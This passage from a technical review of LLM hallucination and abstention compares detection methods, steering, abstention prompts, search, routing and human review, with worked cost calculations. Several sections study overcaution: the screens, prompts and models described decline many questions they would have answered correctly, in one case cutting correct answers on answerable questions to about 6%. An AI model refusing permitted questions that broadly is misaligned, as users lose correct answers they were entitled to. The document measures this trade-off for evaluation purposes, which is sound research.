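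When the models were instructed only to answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, although the questions and the models' stored knowledge were unchanged.

The researchers then re-scored 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, seven of which rely on uncertainty. With answer-only instructions, those seven corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. How useful such a method appears in a study therefore depends on the mix of these two errors.

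Once the instructions allowed "I don't know", the seven detection methods missed 31% of the cases of expressed uncertainty and 50% of the confabulations. Flagging "I don't know" counts as a correct detection if a study defines every incorrect reply as a hallucination, but as a false alarm if it counts only confident errors.

Methods that supplied outside knowledge were not reliable either. They corrected only about 20% of the confabulations, perhaps because they often supplied the wrong information.

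The same differences in definition explain why estimates of how many errors involve stored facts are so far apart.

| Study | The fact counts as stored if the model | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Was right in all six earlier attempts | About 10% (Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA) |
| Calderon and colleagues | Can fill in the source passage | 48% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| Sok and colleagues | Can finish the answer from its first token | 40–50% (13 of 16 models) |
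| Kim and colleagues | Is right at least once across many variations | 62% (two models) |

The questions and models differ too, but the definitions alone could produce much of this spread. Simhi's team would class a fact as missing if the model failed six times, even if the model could fill in the passage, while Kim's team would class it as accessible after a single success. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer, so a user who reworded such a question once would probably still get a wrong answer.

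### Measuring the split for one model and subject

A developer needs to know how many errors a usable prompt could fix, which none of these percentages measures directly. Four steps would give a reasonable estimate:

1. Collect several hundred questions on the subject, from well known to obscure. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) offers a model for this, with 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia divided into 13 subjects and ten levels of popularity.
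2. Ask each question about 20 times in its original wording, then in about ten paraphrases, with reasoning on and off. Kim and colleagues found that their labels became stable at about ten paraphrases.
3. For the questions that the model still gets wrong, give it the source passage up to the answer and see whether it can continue.
4. Run the same tests on similar facts that the model cannot have stored, such as events after its training ended. Any successes there are guesses.

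The fourth step allows a correction. If s is the share of facts that the model has stored, o the share that pass the test, and g the share of unseen facts that pass by guessing, then

s = (o − g) ÷ (1 − g)

If a model passes the passage test on 30% of the questions it failed and on 10% of the unseen facts, it has stored about 22% of the facts those failed questions ask for. This assumes the model always passes when it has stored the fact, so the true share could be higher.

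Repeated failure does not prove that a fact is missing. A model that fails all 20 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 14%. When Xia and colleagues gave models 20 more attempts at English words the models had already missed 21 times, the models recovered 11% of the words.

If a fixed prompt or reasoning makes the model answer one kind of question correctly most of the time, the developer can use it for those questions. If the right answer appears only occasionally, the system also needs a way to recognise it. Some facts are stored, but the model recalls them only when it sees the source passage or the first token of the answer. Since the system would need the source or the answer to get these facts, in practice it should treat them as missing and search or abstain.

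Results from one subject may not apply to another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used questions for which sources report two different answers. Models gave both answers 38.7% of the time for people, organisations and events, but only 6.2% for consumer products. Further training can also change the results. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialist subject lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so they don't prove that the model still stored the answers it no longer gave. A developer should repeat the measurements after any such training.

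## How many correct answers are lost for each error avoided?

A system that withholds risky answers will also withhold some correct ones. Blocking half of a model's answers at random would halve both its errors and its correct answers. A lower error count is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of questions the system still answers.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more correct answers, but these results don't show which is better at choosing what to decline. The second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison either holds the share of questions answered equal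 or uses a score that penalizes both errors and lost answers.

### One screen, two sets of questions

Suppose a model would get 120 of 1,000 questions wrong. A screen flags 70% of those, but also 20% of the questions the model would get right. If the system declines every flagged question, it avoids 84 errors and loses 176 correct answers. On a harder set of 1,000 questions, where the model would get 400 wrong, the same screen avoids 280 errors and loses 120 correct answers.

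| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without the screen | 120 | 400 |
| Errors avoided | 84 | 280 |
| Correct answers lost | 176 | 120 |
| Share of remaining answers that are wrong | 4.9% | 20% |
| Break-even cost of an error | 2.1 | 0.43 |

The last row is the cost at which declining starts to pay, if a correct answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0:

break-even cost = (share of right answers flagged ÷ share of wrong answers flagged) × (right answers ÷ wrong answers)

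The share of flagged questions that the model would have answered correctly depends on how often the model is wrong on these questions, as well as on the screen. On the easier set, that share was 68%, so declining the flagged questions makes sense only when errors do serious harm. A pub quiz app should leave this screen off for easy questions but might still use it for hard ones.

Testing on a mixture can hide this. On both sets together, the screen avoids 364 errors and loses 296 correct answers. If each error avoided counts as much as each correct answer lost, that is a net gain of 68 points. Screening only the harder set would gain 160 points.

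Strong models' results are closer to those on the easier set. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 answers right and 12 wrong per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, which would put this screen's break-even point at about 1.9. A real screen's error rates would also change between sets. If it partly detects difficulty, as many probes seem to, it will probably flag a larger share of the correct answers on hard questions. Developers should therefore measure both rates on the questions their users ask.

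### The rates that published methods achieve

The same calculation works for several methods described in earlier sections. The last column shows how many correct answers would have been lost for each error avoided by blocking answers at random on the same test.

| Method | Test | Correct answers lost per error avoided | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification (Llama 65B) | Lists of people | 0.09 | 0.20 |
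| Training with a 1-point penalty (Qwen3.5-4B) | MATH | 0.18 | 7.8 |
| Full I-CALM prompt (GPT-5 mini) | PopQA | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Training with a 1-point penalty (Qwen3-1.7B) | MedMCQA | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Option to abstain (GPT-4o) | SimpleQA, multiple choice | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Training with a 10-point penalty (Qwen3.5-4B) | MATH | 3.0 | 7.8 |

Chain-of-verification appears to lose the fewest correct answers for each error avoided, partly because Llama's lists were already mostly wrong, so even random deletion would have removed few correct names. Training with a 1-point penalty on MATH did far better relative to chance. GPT-4o's abstentions were only slightly better than random ones.

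As a method becomes stricter, it also loses more correct answers for each error avoided. On MATH, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 points lost about 8 correct answers for each further error avoided. An average over the whole range of penalties would hide how poor the ratio was at this last step.

### Models that decline half of the questions

*KGHaluBench* shows that models with similar abstention rates can perform very differently. It picks a random entity from Wikidata, such as an actor or a painting, and asks the model for a short overview that includes three particular facts. Software sorts the replies into abstentions, descriptions that match the entity and descriptions that do not, then checks the facts in the matching ones. The shares below come from the published rates, and the last column covers only the questions each model answered.

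| Model | Declined | Matched | Did not match | Mismatches among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 50% | 46% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 78% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 39% | 30% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3% | 39% | 59% | 60% |

A model's reliability can hardly be judged from its abstention rate alone. GPT-oss-20B declined more questions than any other model in the test, yet half of the descriptions it gave were of the wrong entity. GPT-5-Mini declined nearly as many questions and rarely got the entity wrong.

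Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B matched equally often, and both got about half of the facts wrong in their matching descriptions. Gemma's 29 extra answers per 100 questions therefore look like pure guessing.

In another pair, the more cautious model lost more matches for each mismatch it avoided. GPT-5-Mini produced 18 fewer mismatches per 100 questions than GPT-4.1-mini, but also 32 fewer matches, or about 1.8 for each mismatch avoided. Their overall scores were still nearly equal (49.6% and 48.1%) because an abstention earns one of the three available points. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models did. The benchmark's ranking therefore depends on how many points it gives for abstaining.

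### Prompting and steering in one model

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed how cautious a single model was. The model, LLaVA 1.6, answers questions about images. Their main test, UNK-VQA, includes questions that do not fit the picture, and every question has "Unanswerable" as an option.

One study compared an abstention prompt with steering, which alters the model's hidden states. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active when the model correctly abstains and others that are active when it correctly answers. Steering strengthens the abstention features and weakens the answering ones while the model reads the question. The adjustments are stronger when the abstention features are already active. Steering added about 1% to the running time.

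They also tried simply adding a fixed bonus to the model's score for "Unanswerable".

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Steering, chosen strength | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Steering, highest strength | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| Bonus of 2 for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| Bonus of 5 for "Unanswerable" | 9.2% | 88.4% |

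With the prompt, the model abstained on nearly every unanswerable question but almost stopped answering the others correctly. Steering changed both rates less. Hasanov and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the two columns, 2ab ÷ (a + b), which is low whenever either number is low. Steering scores 38.7 and the prompt 11.5. A simple average reverses the order, with 50.0 for the prompt and 40.9 for steering, but choosing "Unanswerable" every time would also average 50.

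Comparing methods at similar levels of caution is more informative. The strongest steering and a bonus of 2 give almost identical results, so steering improves very little on the cruder method in this test. The prompt's results are close to what a bonus between 5 and 7 would give. The prompt seems to have made LLaVA much more cautious without making it worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

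The prompt was also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the layer and strength of the steering using separate validation questions but report only one wording of the prompt for images. That wording told the model to abstain if the answer needed knowledge "not present in the image", which could rule out many ordinary questions. The same prompt barely affected the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, whose accuracy went from 43.4% to 43.0% on answerable questions and from 12.6% to 16.4% on unanswerable ones.

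Results on other tests were mixed. On MM-UPD, a model earns credit only if it answers a question correctly and abstains on an unsolvable version of it. LLaVA averaged 38.4% unaided, 44.4% with steering, 46.8% with the prompt and 49.2% with both. On written maths problems, steering beat the prompt. With steering, Qwen got 69.2% of the answerable problems and 88.2% of the unanswerable ones right, compared with 67.5% and 82.4% with the prompt. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, neither steering nor the prompt improved the harmonic mean over the unaided model's.

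### What to do with a flagged question

All of these trade-offs assume that a flagged question goes unanswered, but a system has other options.

| Response | If the model would have been right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The user loses a correct answer | Easy questions with many false alarms |
| Search | The user usually still gets an answer | Questions with no answer, or misleading results |
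| Use a stronger model | The user usually still gets an answer | Facts that both models lack |
| Refer to a person | The user waits for an answer | Errors that cost less than the person's time |

#### Searching

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from about 54% to 48%, mostly because of one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, it fell by an average of about 2.5 points.

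Based on these averages, search produces more correct replies unless roughly two-thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable. It also doubled the cost per correct reply, from 382 to 765 units, where one unit is the cost of generating one token. Both results are reasons to check whether a question has an answer before searching.

#### Using a stronger model

Passing a question to another model can be very cheap when the first model indicates that it has no answer. In *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, Tariq and Guinan (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 144 multiple-choice biology questions without search. It got 85 right and left 16 unanswered. Sending those 16 to GPT-5.6 Luna raised the total to 92 correct and the cost per 1,000 questions from $0.64 to $0.71. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 for all 144 questions gave 99 correct answers but cost $7.86 per 1,000. The sample is small, and the gain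 in correct answers doesn't show how many of the 16 questions Luna got wrong.

Sending a question to a stronger model helps only if that model knows what the weaker one doesn't. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, abandoned their test on PopQA because both models lacked the facts. The approach worked better on GSM8K maths problems, where they sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 1B and sent the question to the 12B version when the answers disagreed. Sending 56% of the questions to the larger model this way gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% when the same number were chosen at random and 48.4% when the larger model answered every question.

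The ten samples made this system about 39% more expensive than always using the larger model. With five samples, it was cheaper, with equal or better accuracy. In 4.3% of the cases where the system passed a question to the larger model, the small model had been right and the larger one was wrong.

Because models often fail on the same questions, it can be worthwhile to let a smaller model decline a question without consulting a larger one. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, found that this increased abstentions by 4.1% on average across six benchmarks, while reducing cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

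When errors are expensive, it may be better to use a large model from the start. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) adds up the dollar costs of computing, delay, errors and abstentions. On hard maths problems, with no charge for delay, a large model alone usually beat a system that tried a smaller model first once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a system whose first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was unusually good at judging its own answers.

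#### Referring to a person

Human review costs far more than any of these model calls. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for when it pays, assuming that the person is always right and the model's confidence is well calibrated. The system should refer a question when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

Zellinger and Thomson estimate from malpractice payouts that a wrong medical diagnosis costs about $333. This excludes harm to patients who never sue, so the true cost is probably much higher. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the cost of having an expert assess one research proposal at $54.90. Reviewing a medical question is a different task, but it could plausibly take a similar amount of skilled time. With these rough figures, the system should refer a question to an expert whenever the model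 is less than about 84% likely to be right.

In the easier set of the worked example, having a person review the 260 flagged questions would cost about $14,300 and prevent about $28,000 worth of errors, without losing the 176 correct answers in that group. The other 740 answers are 95% right, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves. In the harder set, even the unflagged answers are only 80% right, so a person should review every answer, and screening the questions first doesn't help.

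Reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, so *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates the combined results of the model and its reviewers. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that reviewers should decide which answers to check first by considering how much an error would matter and how easily it could be corrected, as well as how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### What a fair comparison would need

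Prompts, screens and trained abstention are hard to compare because a trained model may also have become better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects. If e is the original error rate and c is the coverage, then

error rate among answers = e ÷ c − g − d × (1 − c) ÷ c

Here g is the net number of errors that the method turned into correct answers, divided by the number of questions answered. d is the share of declined questions that the model would originally have got wrong. In the harder set above, e is 0.4, c is 0.6, g is 0 and d is 0.7, which gives the 20% in the table.

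They applied this to TruthRL, a training method with a 1-point penalty for errors, and to an external threshold on the untrained model, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the threshold. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more accurately, since the two were about equally good at choosing what to decline (d was about 84% for TruthRL and 85% for the threshold).

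The researchers then trained the same models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. This combination had a lower error rate than three versions of TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Researchers who study trained abstention should therefore include an accuracy-trained model with an external threshold. Otherwise, they may credit abstention training with gains that any extra training would have brought.

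A fair test would start every method from the same model, tune it on the same validation questions, and try several wordings of each prompt. The test set should contain easy, hard and unanswerable questions in the proportions that users ask them, with results reported separately for each type. For methods with an adjustable threshold, the results should include right, wrong and withheld answers across the whole range of coverage. A prompt or trained model with only one setting can then be compared with these methods at the same coverage.

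The test should also include a simple baseline that withholds answers at random and another that withholds answers to the questions that look hardest. The second matters because a question's apparent difficulty can predict errors about as well as repeated sampling. On a synthetic arithmetic test by Pishehvar and colleagues, sampling ten answers per question predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, and counting the digits and operations in the question did about as well with no extra model calls. The testers should also count every extra model call, search and minute of human review, and follow each flagged question until the user has an answer or a refusal.
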